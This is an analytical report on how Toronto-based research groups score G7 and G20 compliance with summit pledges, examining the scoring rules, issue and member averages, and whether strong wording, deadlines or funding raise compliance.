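The Global Governance Program suggests comparing summit scores with how well governments keep promises at home. It cites the Polimeter, a project at Laval University in Quebec, which found that the Canadian governments elected between 2004 and 2011 had fulfilled an average of 33 percent of their campaign pledges after one year and 72 percent by the end of their terms. These figures are better compared with the 66 percent of full marks. Even so, parties write campaign promises for a term of about four years, and few such promises would be as easy to satisfy as one to take "actions that support biological diversity".

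### Rules that raise or lower the scores

The manual's main rule lowers scores by giving a member −1 when an analyst has searched every available source and found no evidence either way. The template at the back of the manual instead leaves cases without data out of the calculation. If seven members receive full marks on a pledge and there is no evidence about the eighth, the average is 88 percent under the main rule and 100 percent under the template.

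The effect on the overall Kananaskis score is limited, though, because members received only nine marks of −1. Even if all nine reflected missing evidence, which is very unlikely, leaving them out would raise the score only from 80 percent to 85. The rule also does not explain Japan's last place, since Japan received just one −1.

Several other rules raise scores, and their effect is harder to measure. A member can get full marks for a pledge that it had already fulfilled, such as ratifying a treaty. It can also get credit for a multiyear budget that it announced shortly before the summit, if much of the money flows during the scoring period. Analysts should look for proof that the government spent the money. If they can't find any, they may still count the announcement as long as they justify assuming that the money was spent.

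The rules do not require that a pledge caused a government's action, so a government also earns marks for what it would have done anyway. Every member received full marks for border management in both 2024 and 2025. Voters in most of these countries had been demanding stricter border controls for years, so the perfect scores are very weak evidence of the G7's influence.

Many small actions can also add up to full compliance. When analysts find a great deal of evidence, such as the 36 actions by the United States in the manual's example, they need to include only enough to justify full marks, "at a minimum of about eight" actions. The general rules set no minimum size for an action. Under them, analysts weigh the cumulative effect of the actions, and a single action rarely deserves a score on its own. Individual guidelines can be stricter. Under those for quantum skills, weak actions alone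 could never earn more than a partial mark. But the same guidelines count "substantial" funding as strong without naming an amount, so the line between strong and weak depends on the analyst.

The manual gives conflicting instructions for multi-year funding pledges. Suppose governments pledge to double a $1 billion fund within six years. Under one passage, analysts should divide the increase equally, which would require about $1.17 billion after the first year. Under another, they should reject equal steps and use a constant growth rate, which would require about $1.12 billion. A contribution of $1.14 billion would therefore pass the growth-rate test but fail the equal-steps test. The manual is also inconsistent about how to divide such pledges among the members. One passage uses the size of each economy, while another recommends using government revenue. On the manual's figures for 2007,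 the United States would owe 46 percent of the G8's total based on the size of its economy, but 26 percent based on government revenue.

On balance, the rules probably produce more generous scores than a strict test would. The one clear downward rule can account for five points at most. The upward rules apply to any of the 106 full marks, and a reader would have to check the evidence behind each one to see how many rest on new and substantial action.

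### Criticisms and the group's replies

The program's own list of limitations includes many of the objections. The program acknowledges that scoring on a three-point scale requires judgement, that no standard test can always apply across countries because governments may carry out the same pledge in different ways, and that some pledges take more than a year. It also accepts that breaking a commitment may sometimes be wise, if conditions have changed dramatically or new knowledge points to a better solution. It responds to this last point by having analysts compare what governments did only with what the leaders promised, whether or not the promise was enough to solve the problem.

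The program calls the scoring guidelines the most controversial part of the process. In its interim report on the 2019 G7 summit, the G7 Research Group wrote that it was reviewing the guidelines after feedback from stakeholders. It had no time to redo the interim research, so it promised to take the comments into account in the final report.

The group usually responds to criticism by publishing the evidence behind each mark, inviting corrections and changing scores when new material appears. This is a strength, because anyone who doubts a mark can check the sources. However, the group keeps all feedback anonymous, so readers can't tell whether a mark rose because an independent expert found an error or because a government sent in a list of its achievements. Governments have a strong incentive to report their achievements but none to report their failures.

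Researchers normally check whether scores depend on the analyst by having two people score the same cases separately and reporting how often they agree. The manual's chapters on measurement contain no such figure and do not require double scoring. The method relies on common guidelines and review by editors. Editors can catch mistakes, but an editor who reads a finished argument for +1 is not judging the case independently. Editors also miss some errors. For example, the summary of the final Kananaskis report lists border management at 94 percent, while the tables show 100.

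Disagreement over marks would affect some scores more than others. Changing one mark by one step moves the overall average by only 0.3 percentage points. Sixteen such changes, or one mark in ten, would move it by five points if they all went in the same direction, but random errors would mostly cancel out. A member's score is more sensitive, because each step is worth 2.5 points. Canada is one step behind the European Union, and France and the United States are two steps behind Germany and Italy, so a different team of analysts could easily rank them differently. The 12-step gap between the European Union and Japan would be much harder to explain by chance. Scores for single pledges are the most sensitive, since each step moves them by more than six points.

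Another objection is that the method counts all pledges equally. A reiterated commitment to peace in the Middle East counts as much as a pledge to dismantle the criminal groups behind migrant smuggling. The Global Governance Program concedes that most work on compliance has treated commitments this way, and that rating the ambition of each one would take a lot of time. In March 2026 Kirton proposed a shortcut that classifies pledges by the strength of their verbs and gives half credit for pledges with weaker verbs.

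## The 2024 Rio de Janeiro G20 summit and differences between issue areas

G20 leaders made 174 commitments at the Rio de Janeiro summit on 18 and 19 November 2024. Wu and Kaur (2025), in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, scored 13 of them on the scale that the Toronto groups use for the G7. They assessed 21 members, including the African Union for the first time. Average compliance was 64 percent at the interim stage, on 31 May 2025, and 70 percent in the final report. No G20 summit had received a lower final score since Toronto in 2010, with 64 percent.

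| Pledge | Full | Partial | None | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chains for the energy transition | 18 | 3 | 0 | 93% |
| Disaster risk reduction | 16 | 4 | 1 | 86% |
| Biodiversity | 15 | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Inclusive health systems | 15 | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Fiscal policy | 15 | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Transparency of digital platforms | 13 | 7 | 1 | 79% |
| Greenhouse gas reductions | 9 | 10 | 2 | 67% |
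| World Bank finance for poorer countries | 5 | 15 | 0 | 63% |
| African Union integration | 9 | 8 | 4 | 62% |
| Women in the labour market | 9 | 7 | 5 | 60% |
| Fertilizer shortages | 5 | 13 | 3 | 55% |
| Reform of global institutions | 4 | 14 | 3 | 52% |
| Humanitarian aid in Gaza and Lebanon | 2 | 16 | 3 | 48% |

Members earned full marks in 135 of 272 cases, just under half. They earned partial marks, which count as half credit, in 112 cases, and these account for about 21 of the 70 points in the overall score. Every pledge had at least one member that fell short of full marks.

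Brazil and the European Union had the highest scores, at 92 percent, followed by Japan and the United Kingdom at 88. Australia, Canada, Italy and South Korea scored 81 percent, China, France and Germany 77, Indonesia 73, and India and South Africa 69. Türkiye scored 65 percent, Mexico 62, the African Union 58, Saudi Arabia 50, and Argentina and Russia 42. The United States was last with 27 percent. A host can score below average, as India did for its own summit in 2023, with 72 percent against an average of 85.

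The American score had been 94 percent for that summit. Joe Biden accepted the Rio pledges two months before he left office, so analysts mostly judged Donald Trump's administration on Biden's promises. The United States received eight of the 25 marks of −1. Without the United States, the average would be 72 percent, so the other members also did much worse than in the previous cycle.

The report's cover gives 5 November 2025 as the end of the scoring period, but its introduction gives 20 August. The text also gives disaster risk reduction a score of 88 percent, although the marks work out to 86.

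### Scoring a summit that a member boycotted

Trump's government boycotted the next summit, held in Johannesburg on 22 and 23 November 2025. Seventeen countries and two regional organisations backed the declaration, but Argentina refused, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Diplomacy in troubled times*. The G20 Research Group counted 195 commitments in it, judged most of them weak, and expected compliance to be low. The group also assessed whether the summit met its goals, but that assessment does not cover what governments did afterwards.

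The boycott complicates the scoring because a commitment has to be collective, and the United States did not commit to anything in Johannesburg. Giving it −1 would treat its refusal to commit as a failure to comply, while scoring it like any other member would give it credit whenever its policies happened to match a text it had rejected. The most defensible treatment is to leave it out as "not applicable", as Wu and Kaur did with the African Union on World Bank finance. The same argument applies to Argentina.

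Leaving them out would also make the average look better. Excluding both countries raises the Rio average from 70 percent to 74, so anyone comparing a Johannesburg average without them to Rio should use the 74 percent figure.

### Averages by issue

The G20 averages in *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton, 2026) cover 447 assessments of pledges made from 2008 to 2024. The G7 figures in this table come from the subject chapters of *G7 France*, and nearly all stop at the 2024 summit. The number of scored pledges is in brackets.

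| Issue | G7 | G20 |
|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomic policy | 85% (34) | 81% (40) |
| Terrorism | – | 77% (6) |
| Financial regulation | – | 76% (24) |
| Labour and employment | – | 76% (30) |
| Taxation | – | 75% (34) |
| Digital technology | 74% (22) | 75% (19) |
| Migration and refugees | – | 74% (3) |
| Energy | 85% (33) | 71% (28) |
| Health | 76% (106) | 70% (32) |
| Climate change | 74% (103) | 70% (55) |
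| Food and agriculture | – | 70% (16) |
| Infrastructure | – | 70% (9) |
| Reform of financial institutions | – | 69% (11) |
| Environment | – | 69% (13) |
| Development | 77% (62) | 68% (61) |
| Trade | 70% (55) | 67% (30) |
| Gender equality | 74% (53) | 65% (19) |
| Crime and corruption | – | 60% (16) |
| Regional security | 83% (19, Ukraine only) | 48% (1) |
| All subjects | 78% | 71% (447) |

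Many of these differences, such as the three points by which trade scores below climate, are too small to mean much. The G20's 48 percent for regional security is the score of a single pledge, made at Rio, on Gaza and Lebanon. Scores for the 13 Rio pledges have a standard deviation of about 15 points. If pledges at other summits vary as much, the standard error of an average is 15 divided by the square root of the number of pledges, or about 4 points for 16 pledges and 2 points for 55. On that basis, only two of the 19 G20 subjects are more than two standard errors from the overall 71 percent, with macroeconomic policy above it and crime and corruption below. This test is rough because the Toronto groups do not choose pledges at random.

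Long-run averages can also hide large changes. G7 compliance on climate change rose to 91 percent for 2023 and fell to 50 percent for 2024, according to the G7 Research Group's *G7 performance on climate change* (2026). *G7 performance on trade* (Davies, 2026) covers 55 pledges made between 1975 and 2024. Compliance averaged 70 percent overall, but 52 percent for the summits up to 2003 and 78 percent for those since, according to the G7 Research Group's figures.

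A few of the published averages contradict one another. Scott's *G7 performance on digitalisation* gives an average of 74 percent for 22 digital technology pledges, with a low of 72 percent for the 2019 summit and highs of 100, 97 and 94 percent for 2000, 2023 and 2024. These numbers cannot all be right, because even if each of the three best summits contributed only one pledge, the other 19 would have to average about 70 percent, which is below the lowest year. The member averages in the same chapter work out at 77 percent. Earlier scores do not explain the lower figure. The G8 Research Group's *G7/8 Compliance Assessments, Overall and by Issue, 1996-2002* (2003) lists information technology at +0.57 for 1996–97 and +1 for 2000–01, equal to 79 and 100 percent. The true average is probably at least 77 percent.

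The disagreement on energy is smaller. *G7 performance on energy* (Kokotsis) reports 85 percent compliance, while *G7 performance on climate* (Pirzada 2026) reports 83 percent for what appear to be the same 33 pledges. The eight members Kokotsis lists average 85 percent, so the lower figure may include Russia, which belonged to the group for some of those years.

### Averages by member

In the G20, compliance varies more by member than by subject. The nine subjects with more than 20 scored pledges range from 67 to 81 percent. Among the members, averaging the final scores in Wu and Kaur's table gives 88 percent for the European Union, 87 for Canada and the United Kingdom, and 86 for Germany and Australia. At the other end are Indonesia, Argentina and Saudi Arabia with 64 percent and Türkiye with 62. These averages cover 17 summits. They leave out Washington in 2008, where the researchers scored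 only one pledge, and Rome in 2021, because the table's entries for Rome are corrupt. (It pairs a score of −0.23 for Argentina with 76 percent, but −0.23 converts to 38.)

Kokotsis found the opposite pattern in her early study, but she compared only Canada and the United States, and the G20's members differ much more in wealth and administrative capacity. They also differ in how easily volunteers in Toronto can follow their actions. Analysts read some of the Argentine government's announcements through Google Translate. Because analysts score a lack of evidence as −1, a government that publishes little, or publishes in a language they don't read, may score lower than it deserves.

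Language is a less convincing explanation for Italy's low scores, because Italy publishes a great deal and belongs to the G7. *G7 performance on macroeconomic policy* (Aslam 2026) gives Italy an average of 71 percent, the lowest of the current G7 members. Italy also has the lowest averages on energy (68 percent), health (63 percent, in the G7 Research Group's *G7 performance on health*) and digital technology (51 percent). In an older data set introduced by Kirton, Italy scored 63 percent across all subjects, compared with 83 percent for the United Kingdom and 82 percent for Canada. Only Russia, then still a member, scored lower, at 62 percent.

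### The G20's review of itself

At Rio, the leaders asked for an evaluation of the G20 since 2008. South Africa's G20 Presidency carried it out in 2025, using a survey of members, written contributions, discussions among sherpas and an advisory panel. The resulting G20@20 review concluded that the G20 had been most effective in crises, and that its swift action had kept the financial crisis of 2008–09 and the Covid-19 pandemic from causing deeper downturns.

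Compliance scores only partly fit that judgement. The Riyadh summit of 2020, held during the pandemic, scored 86 percent, but the London and Pittsburgh summits of 2009 scored 62 percent each, the lowest averages in the series. This may be partly because the average gives a stimulus that helped prevent a depression no more weight than a minor pledge. The review depended heavily on governments' opinions of their own work, so neither source is conclusive about how effective the G20 was in 2009.

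Members also told the reviewers that a widening agenda and poor continuity between presidencies had made the group less effective. According to The Citizen's *G20@20 report*, they suggested merging, pausing or shelving some working groups. The review recommended focusing on 13 subjects, including growth, taxation, trade, health, climate and anticorruption.

Kirton compared the subjects the review recommended with the compliance record and found a mixed match. Macroeconomic policy, financial regulation, employment, taxation and digital technology scored above average, while climate, food, health, development and trade scored below. The review omitted terrorism and migration, which had scored above average, though based on only nine pledges between them. Kirton counted crime and corruption among the subjects the review discarded, but anticorruption is on the review's list, and that category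 has the lowest average of any with more than one scored pledge.

Kirton also argued that a longer agenda goes with better compliance, because subjects with many commitments tend to have high scores. Across the 19 subjects, the correlation between the number of commitments and the compliance average is about 0.4. But it falls to about −0.1 without the two extreme cases, which are macroeconomic policy, with 530 commitments and the highest score, and regional security, with five commitments, only one of which was scored. The scores therefore give the G20 little reason to lengthen or shorten its agenda.

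### Why some subjects score higher

Governments should find it easier to keep a promise when they control the means to carry it out. The Rio results mostly fit this pattern. Finance ministries set budgets, and fiscal policy scored 83 percent. Reform of the United Nations and aid to Gaza needed the agreement of others, and most members got only partial marks for them. Fertilizer is an exception. Governments can support local production and more efficient use by themselves, but that pledge scored 55 percent.

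Dobson (2026) reported in *G7 performance on development* that high compliance consistently came from cheap actions that leaders could take directly. This is plausible, but because the actions were both cheap and under leaders' direct control, the finding doesn't show which of the two matters more. Testing them separately would require compliance scores for expensive pledges that a government fully controls, such as a large increase in aid, and for cheap pledges that depend on other people.

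The evidence that domestic support affects compliance is better, because it includes changes within a single country or subject. The United States earned full marks on only two Rio pledges, energy supply chains and fertilizer, which both suited an administration that wanted more production at home. It scored −1 on biodiversity, gender equality and disaster risk reduction. The pledges had not changed since Biden accepted them, nor had the country's capacity to carry them out.

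Compliance with the G7's pledges on Ukraine also suggests that political attention matters. *G7 France* reports 100 percent compliance for both 2014 and 2022, immediately after the Russian invasions, but only 56 percent for 2016. Governments' control over sanctions and aid cannot have changed that much between 2014 and 2016. The drop may reflect declining political attention, although the leaders also made different promises each year.

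Another common explanation is that members comply more when a strong international organisation monitors them and gives them a place to work together. Kirton matched six of the review's priority subjects with such organisations, for example taxation with the OECD and trade with the World Trade Organization (WTO), and found that they averaged 74 percent, against 71 percent for all subjects. Most of that advantage comes from macroeconomic policy, which he matched with the IMF; the other five average 72 percent when weighted by the number of pledges. Development and trade, the fields of the World Bank and the WTO, score only 68 and 67 percent.

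Naming an organisation in a pledge has no consistent effect on compliance either. Compliance averages 79 percent for G7 climate pledges that mention the United Nations climate convention, five points above the climate average, and 79 percent for trade pledges that mention the WTO, nine points above the trade average. But as Kokotsis noted, energy pledges that refer to outside agencies average 78 percent, seven points below the energy average. If strong organisations were the main cause of compliance, these energy pledges should also be above their average.

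### How the scorers' choices affect the differences

Some of the variation comes from which pledges the researchers scored and how they interpreted them. Trade pledges once dealt largely with opening markets, which hurts protected industries. Since 2020 they have also covered supply chains, critical minerals and security, and the G7 Research Group found that pledges linked to these topics scored higher than other trade pledges. Governments may have become better at keeping trade promises since 2003, but the kinds of promises they make have also changed.

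A comparison within Europe shows how much scores depend on whose conduct the analysts think they are judging. The European Union sets trade policy for its members, so France, Germany and Italy apply the same tariffs. Yet in an older G7 Research Group data set with 38 trade pledges, the Union averaged +0.64, Germany +0.38, Italy +0.03 and France −0.11. Part of the gap may reflect real differences in conduct, since a government can resist concessions in Brussels before the Union acts, but the gap is very wide for governments that share one trade policy.

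The guidelines for Rio's fiscal pledge were easy to satisfy in another way. Wu and Kaur divided the pledge into five parts: sustainable finances, larger reserves, policies friendly to growth, public investment and private investment. Strong action on four earned the full score of +1. Spending cuts can count towards the first two parts and new spending towards the others, so governments with opposite policies can both score well. Argentina, which was cutting its budget sharply, and Russia, which was at war, both got +1. The evidence for Argentina included a decree approving a new IMF loan and a minister's speech at a farm show.

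The 83 percent figure may therefore be due as much to the pledge's breadth as to finance ministries' control over budgets. The same could be true of the G20's long-run lead on macroeconomic policy, but determining whether it is would require reading all 40 sets of guidelines.

### Emission cuts in line with 1.5°C

In the Rio declaration, the leaders recognised a "need for deep, rapid and sustained reductions" in emissions, on a scale consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. This wording is not obviously a promise to act, but under the scoring guidelines in Wu and Kaur's report, "need" can be interpreted as "we commit to". The sentence was therefore counted as a commitment, and members' compliance with it was scored at 67 percent.

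To earn full marks, a member had to take strong action on carbon dioxide, on most of five other greenhouse gases or groups of gases, and on most of five economic sectors. Strong actions included investing in renewable energy and capturing methane from landfills. Weak actions, such as making statements or attending meetings, were enough for a partial mark if they covered most of the criteria. Any action during the scoring period counted as "rapid". The guidelines treated "sustained" cuts as too hard to measure over a short period and used the criteria for "deep" cuts instead. They did not require analysts to check whether a member's emissions had fallen.

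The evidence counted toward Australia's score of +1 ranged from 19 energy projects with a combined capacity of 6.4 gigawatts to 1.8 million Australian dollars in grants for farm research. It also included a solar farm expected to save 44,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly one ten-thousandth of Australia's annual emissions.

The marks for Argentina and the United States are hard to reconcile. Argentina got −1, partly because it was expanding a gas pipeline and President Javier Milei had said he was considering leaving the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. The United States got 0, even though Trump had ordered its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2025. Analysts may have given it credit for individual states' actions, which the method allows.

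The outcome looks much worse than 67 percent. Global emissions rose 2.3 percent in 2024, to 57.7 billion tonnes, according to the United Nations Environment Programme. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that keeping warming to 1.5°C would require a cut of about 43 percent between 2019 and 2030. In *G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time* (Elliott, 2026), the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, examined the members' first progress reports under the Paris Agreement and described global climate action as falling short.

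Emissions respond slowly to policy, so a solar farm approved in June is unlikely to affect that year's total. A 67 percent score is compatible with real effort by many governments, but it is not evidence that their emissions were on the 1.5°C pathway the sentence was about.

### Phasing out fossil fuel subsidies

At Pittsburgh in September 2009, the G20 leaders promised to phase out "inefficient" fossil fuel subsidies over the "medium term". Unlike the Rio sentence, this pledge named a specific policy that governments control, because they can raise a regulated fuel price or end a tax break by decree or law. But the leaders did not agree on a list of inefficient subsidies, so each government could decide that its own did not qualify, and they set no specific deadline.

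The missing date is a particular problem for a method that marks governments after each summit. A government that has announced a plan or removed one subsidy can reasonably receive credit for progress that year and again the next. Because "medium term" has no defined end, analysts cannot tell when partial progress should start to count as failure. A government could therefore earn respectable marks for several years in a row while keeping most of its subsidies.

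The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's subsidies for consuming fossil fuels were $312 billion in 2009, more than $1 trillion in 2022, the highest it had recorded, and about $620 billion in 2023. G7 leaders have also kept promising to phase out inefficient subsidies. Kokotsis counted eight such commitments since 2012, which suggests that the phase-out was not close to completion.

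The dollar totals cover the whole world, not only the G20, and they depend on energy prices. The agency mainly measures the gap between what consumers pay and what the fuel would cost at market prices, so the total rises with the oil price even if no government changes its policy. The 2009 figure was unusually low because oil had become cheap during the recession, and the 2022 figure was unusually high because of the war in Ukraine. A fair comparison would use years with similar prices, or count the subsidies that governments had abolished. Still, 14 years is longer than "medium term" usually means, and in 2023 the remaining subsidies were still worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

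## Strong and weak wording at the 1996 Lyon and 2025 Kananaskis summits

A deadline in the G20's pledge on fossil fuel subsidies would have made failure obvious and might have pushed governments to act sooner. Toronto researchers have looked for such effects of wording in the compliance scores since at least 2006. In March 2026, Kirton compared strongly and weakly worded pledges from the G7's 1996 Lyon and 2025 Kananaskis summits.

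### Four properties of a pledge

Pledges differ in strength, which is how firmly the verb commits the leaders, and in precision, which is whether the text names an action that an official could carry out. Some also include a target or a deadline. Ambition depends on substance as well as wording, since it is how far a pledge goes beyond what the leaders' governments already do.

A commitment's wording can be strong in some ways and weak in others. At Rambouillet in 1975, the leaders said they were "determined to overcome high unemployment". The verb is strong and the goal is very ambitious, but the sentence contains no action, number or date. At Lyon in 1996, the leaders called on donors to pay at least half of their 1996 pledges for rebuilding Bosnia by December, and the rest by the following June. That sentence has targets and deadlines, but its verb is weak and the leaders were asking donors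 only to pay what they had already promised.

### High and low binding levels

*Ambition-Adjusted G7 Commitments and Compliance* (Kirton 2026) classes a pledge as high-binding if the members promise to do more than before, and low-binding if they promise no more than before. Verbs such as "adopt", "implement", "enhance" and "dismantle" make a pledge high-binding. "Reaffirm", "continue", "sustain" and "support" make it low-binding, as do promises only to consider, monitor or prepare something. The Kananaskis pledge to "dismantle" smuggling groups is therefore high-binding, and the one to "reiterate our commitment" to peace in the Middle East is low-binding.

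Kirton uses binding level as a quick measure of ambition. This is convenient because a coder can classify a verb in seconds, but the Global Governance Program's coding manual describes binding level as distinct from ambition. The two differ, for example, in the Kananaskis pledge to take "actions that support biological diversity". "Take actions" is on Kirton's list of high-binding phrases, yet almost any conservation program would satisfy the pledge.

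The lists of verbs also conflict. "Support" is low-binding under the 2026 rule. In a list Kirton added to the manual in 2020, "support" is low but "will support" and "are committed to support" are high. "Promote" is high in both lists, but another passage recommends treating it as low, like other verbs that only sometimes signal a commitment. "Agree" is high under that passage and low in the 2020 list. At Kananaskis, the pledge on skills for quantum technology begins with "Support initiatives", but the program counts it as high-binding, presumably because the same sentence contains "promote".

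Kirton used the binding levels to argue that the G7 has become less ambitious. By his count, 14 of the 15 commitments made at Rambouillet were high-binding (93 percent), compared with 65 of 128 at Lyon (51 percent) and 12 of the 20 scored at Kananaskis (60 percent). The Kananaskis figure covers only the pledges that analysts chose for scoring, while the other two cover every commitment. Among the pledges scored for Lyon, 12 of 21 were high-binding (57 percent), so the share of scored pledges that were high-binding was nearly the same at Lyon and Kananaskis.

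### The Lyon pledges

Kirton published the score and binding level of each scored Lyon pledge:

| High-binding | Score | Low-binding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget consolidation | 100% | Terrorism | 92% |
| Low inflation | 100% | Information technology for development | 84% |
| New institutions in Bosnia | 100% | Treatments for infectious diseases | 82% |
| Rights of women and children | 92% | Chemical and biological weapons | 67% |
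| Persistent organic pollutants | 79% | Review of environmental agreements | 57% |
| Reform of the UN trade and development body | 77% | Further UN reform | 57% |
| Drug trafficking | 75% | Development aid | 50% |
| World trade agreement | 67% | Sanctions on Iraq and Libya | 25% |
| Employment reforms | 67% | Energy for North Korea | 25% |
| Tax and social security reforms | 67% | | |
| UN finances | 57% | | |
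| The UN's economic and social work | 57% | | |
| **Average** | **78%** | **Average** | **60%** |

(Kirton gave 72 percent as the average for all 21 pledges, but these scores average 70.)

The 18-point gap is about twice its standard error, so it is borderline statistically significant. Much of it comes from the two pledges that scored 25 percent. Without them, the low-binding average rises to 70 percent and the gap shrinks to eight points, which chance could easily produce.

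There is good reason to leave out the pledge on North Korea, in which the leaders "call on the international community" to help fund the organisation that was supplying the country with energy. It fails the collective test because the G7 does not control the international community. Dropping that pledge alone gives a low-binding average of 64 percent. The case for dropping the pledge on Iraq and Libya is weaker, because the leaders promised to enforce UN resolutions and, according to the analysts, mostly didn't. These two failures don't explain the whole gap between high-binding and low-binding pledges, since the median scores, which extreme values affect less, are 76 percent and 57 percent.

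How "support" is coded matters almost as much. Kirton coded "We will support public and private efforts" to spread information technology as low-binding, although the 2020 list classes "will support" as high-binding. He coded the Bosnia pledge as high-binding even though it opens with "We support the High Representative", probably because the leaders go on to promise legal assistance. Recoding only the first pledge would widen the gap to 22 points, and recoding only the second would narrow it to 12.

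### The Kananaskis pledges

The reported gap at Kananaskis is much larger. Kirton used the interim scores and found average compliance of 78 percent for the 12 high-binding pledges and 35 percent for the eight low-binding ones. He called this perhaps paradoxical, since ambitious pledges should be harder to keep.

But the 35 percent is half the average compliance for low-binding pledges, which was about 70 percent. Kirton had already given these pledges half credit, as the calculation in the coding manual shows, so he was comparing halved scores with unhalved ones. The overall interim average confirms this, because 12 pledges at 78 percent and eight at 70 percent average 75 percent, the figure van Nieuwstadt and Goheen reported.

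The remaining gap of about eight points depends on a single pledge. Kirton did not list the eight low-binding pledges, but sorting the 20 texts by his verbs gives averages close to his, at 78 percent for the high-binding pledges and 71 percent for the low-binding ones. The low-binding group includes the roadmap for critical minerals markets, which scored 25 percent. The other seven average 78 percent, the same as the high-binding pledges.

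The roadmap counts as low-binding because the leaders promised only to "develop" it. If the analysts had graded compliance against that weak wording, the low-binding group would probably have scored about as well as the high-binding one.

Halving the scores is also a doubtful way to adjust for ambition, because the result depends on the scale. Kirton halved the percentages and got an adjusted score of 61 percent for the summit. On the original scale from −1 to +1, a score of 70 percent is +0.40. Halving that gives +0.20, or 60 percent, and the summit's adjusted score becomes 71 percent.

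### Strong verbs in larger samples

Two summits are too few to settle whether strong verbs go with higher compliance. The best evidence that they do comes from 29 G20 climate pledges made between 2009 and 2018, which the coding manual lists with their binding levels and compliance scores. The 13 high-binding pledges average 81 percent compliance and the 16 low-binding ones 61 percent, a gap of two and a half standard errors. Since all 29 concern the same subject, differences between issue areas cannot explain the gap. Treating every form of "support" as low-binding would reclassify four pledges and widen the gap, to 86 percent against 63.

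The same comparison shows almost nothing for the G7. Kirton, Warren and Rapson (2021), in *Creating Compliance with G20 and G7 Climate Change Commitments*, found that 54 high-binding G7 climate pledges averaged 75 percent and low-binding ones 72 percent. For G20 pledges made since 2015, they reported a ten-point advantage for high-binding wording, based on seven high-binding pledges and 14 low-binding ones. (Their introduction gives the opposite result for the G20, apparently by mistake.)

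In a larger study, *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* (2020), Kirton and Rapson tried to separate the effect of wording from other influences. They used 5,407 scores for individual members on 277 pledges and controlled for the year and the size of each member's economy. High-binding pledges scored 12 percentage points higher than low-binding ones. Pledges on a subject that G20 ministers had also met to discuss scored four points higher, and pledges that mentioned developing countries scored almost ten points lower.

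Kirton and Rapson reported very small probabilities that these results were due to chance. However, all members are scored on the same wording of a pledge, so the sample for testing the effect of wording is closer to the 277 pledges than to the 5,407 scores. Treating the scores as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. All the variables together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in compliance.

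Rapson and Kirton (2024), in *AI for Global Governance*, trained statistical models on 5,994 member scores for the G7 and 7,940 for the G20. In the G20 model, high-binding language raised compliance by 37 percent. They describe their effects as changes in probability, but the figures are probably changes in odds. One effect is a 166 percent increase for G7 pledges on social policy, which is too large for a probability that starts at 62 percent, the share of G7 pledges that members fully met. If the figures are changes in odds, high-binding language would raise the chance of full compliance from 54 percent, the G20 average, to about 62 percent. They reported no such effect for the G7.

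Rapson and Kirton's best model, a random forest that combines the votes of 500 decision trees, was 86 percent accurate for the G20 and 88 percent for the G7 at predicting whether members would comply, on data held back from training. A simpler regression model was 67 percent accurate, not much better than always guessing that a G7 member will comply. The random forest's accuracy may not carry over to new summits. If they held back individual scores rather than whole pledges, the model was trained on other members' scores for the same pledges, which a forecaster would not have in advance.

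Wording also seems to have had little influence on the model's forecasts for the G20's 2023 New Delhi summit. The model gave eight trade pledges the same probability of compliance, 30 to 40 percent, and listed the same three members as most at risk of failing. One pledge was to "support policies" that help trade, and another was to work for a good outcome at a particular WTO meeting.

Even a reliable correlation would not prove that strong verbs make governments comply. Kirton and Rapson suggest that binding language may create a shared sense of urgency, but they warn against assuming that the effect is causal. Since members can use their veto to soften a text, weak verbs may mark the pledges that some members never wanted to carry out. In that case, replacing "support" with "implement" late in negotiations would change very little. This explanation would also fit the larger gap in the G20,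 whose members disagree more often than the G7's.

### Ambition measured by content

Burton (2016) found in *Do Ambitious G7 Commitments Secure Less Compliance?* that more ambitious pledges tended to have lower compliance. She rated ambition on a four-point scale that did not consider the pledges' verbs. Pledges with neither an instrument, such as a new budget, nor an outcome, such as lower inflation, ranked lowest, followed by those with only an instrument, those with only an outcome, and those with both. Across 108 pledges from six summits, she reported a correlation of −0.78 between ambition and compliance.

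That number probably describes the six summit averages, which Burton also discusses, rather than the 108 individual pledges. If it described the individual pledges, ambition alone would account for about 61 percent of the variation in compliance, far more than all the variables in the later models combined. The 2010 Muskoka summit had the most ambitious pledges and the lowest compliance (73 percent), while the 2015 Elmau summit had the least ambitious pledges and the highest compliance (88 percent). With six data points, chance would produce a correlation that strong about 7 percent of the time. Burton cautioned that changes in the pledges' subjects might explain the pattern.

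Burton's result is compatible with Kirton's because they measured different things. For example, a promise to "reaffirm" both a spending program and the poverty rate it should achieve would be at the top of Burton's scale but in Kirton's lower group.

### Deadlines, targets and money

The Toronto researchers use the term "compliance catalyst" for a feature of a pledge's text that may raise or lower compliance. They have identified more than 20, including targets, deadlines, sums of money and named organisations, and code each as present or absent. Some definitions are loose, such as counting a promise of "full implementation" as a target because they read "full" as 100 percent.

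Kirton, Roudev and Sunderland (2007), in *Making G8 leaders deliver*, tested catalysts in 30 health pledges, a year after Kirton had done the same for finance and development. Larionova, Rakhmangulov and Shelepov (2018), in *G20 Compliance on Commitments by Catalyst Type*, listed average G20 scores for several catalysts. Their results and those of the later studies disagree about deadlines and money:

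| Study | Sample | Dates and deadlines | Targets and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirton (2006) | 42 G7 and G8 finance and development pledges | Timetable: +21 points | No effect |
| Kirton and colleagues (health) | 30 G8 pledges | One year or less: +32 points | No effect reported for money |
| Larionova and colleagues | G20 pledges | Timeline: average of 68% (17 pledges) | Numerical target: average of 60% (2 pledges) |
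| Kirton and Rapson | 277 G20 pledges | Specific date: −15 points | Not tested |
| Kirton and colleagues (climate) | 37 G20 pledges | Six months or less: higher compliance | Not tested |
| Rapson and Kirton | 7,940 G20 member scores | Date: −40%; multi-year timeframe: −37% | Money: −55% |
| *G7 France* | G7 gender equality pledges | Not reported | Both among the highest-scoring catalysts |

Only four of the 30 pledges in the health study had a deadline of a year or less. Those four averaged +0.77, compared with +0.41 for the other 26. The difference of 0.36 is little more than half the +0.65 effect estimated in the regression, so that estimate depends heavily on the other variables in the model. When Kirton and colleagues measured each score relative to the average for its summit, the deadline effect was no longer significant, but they still advised leaders to set one-year deadlines.

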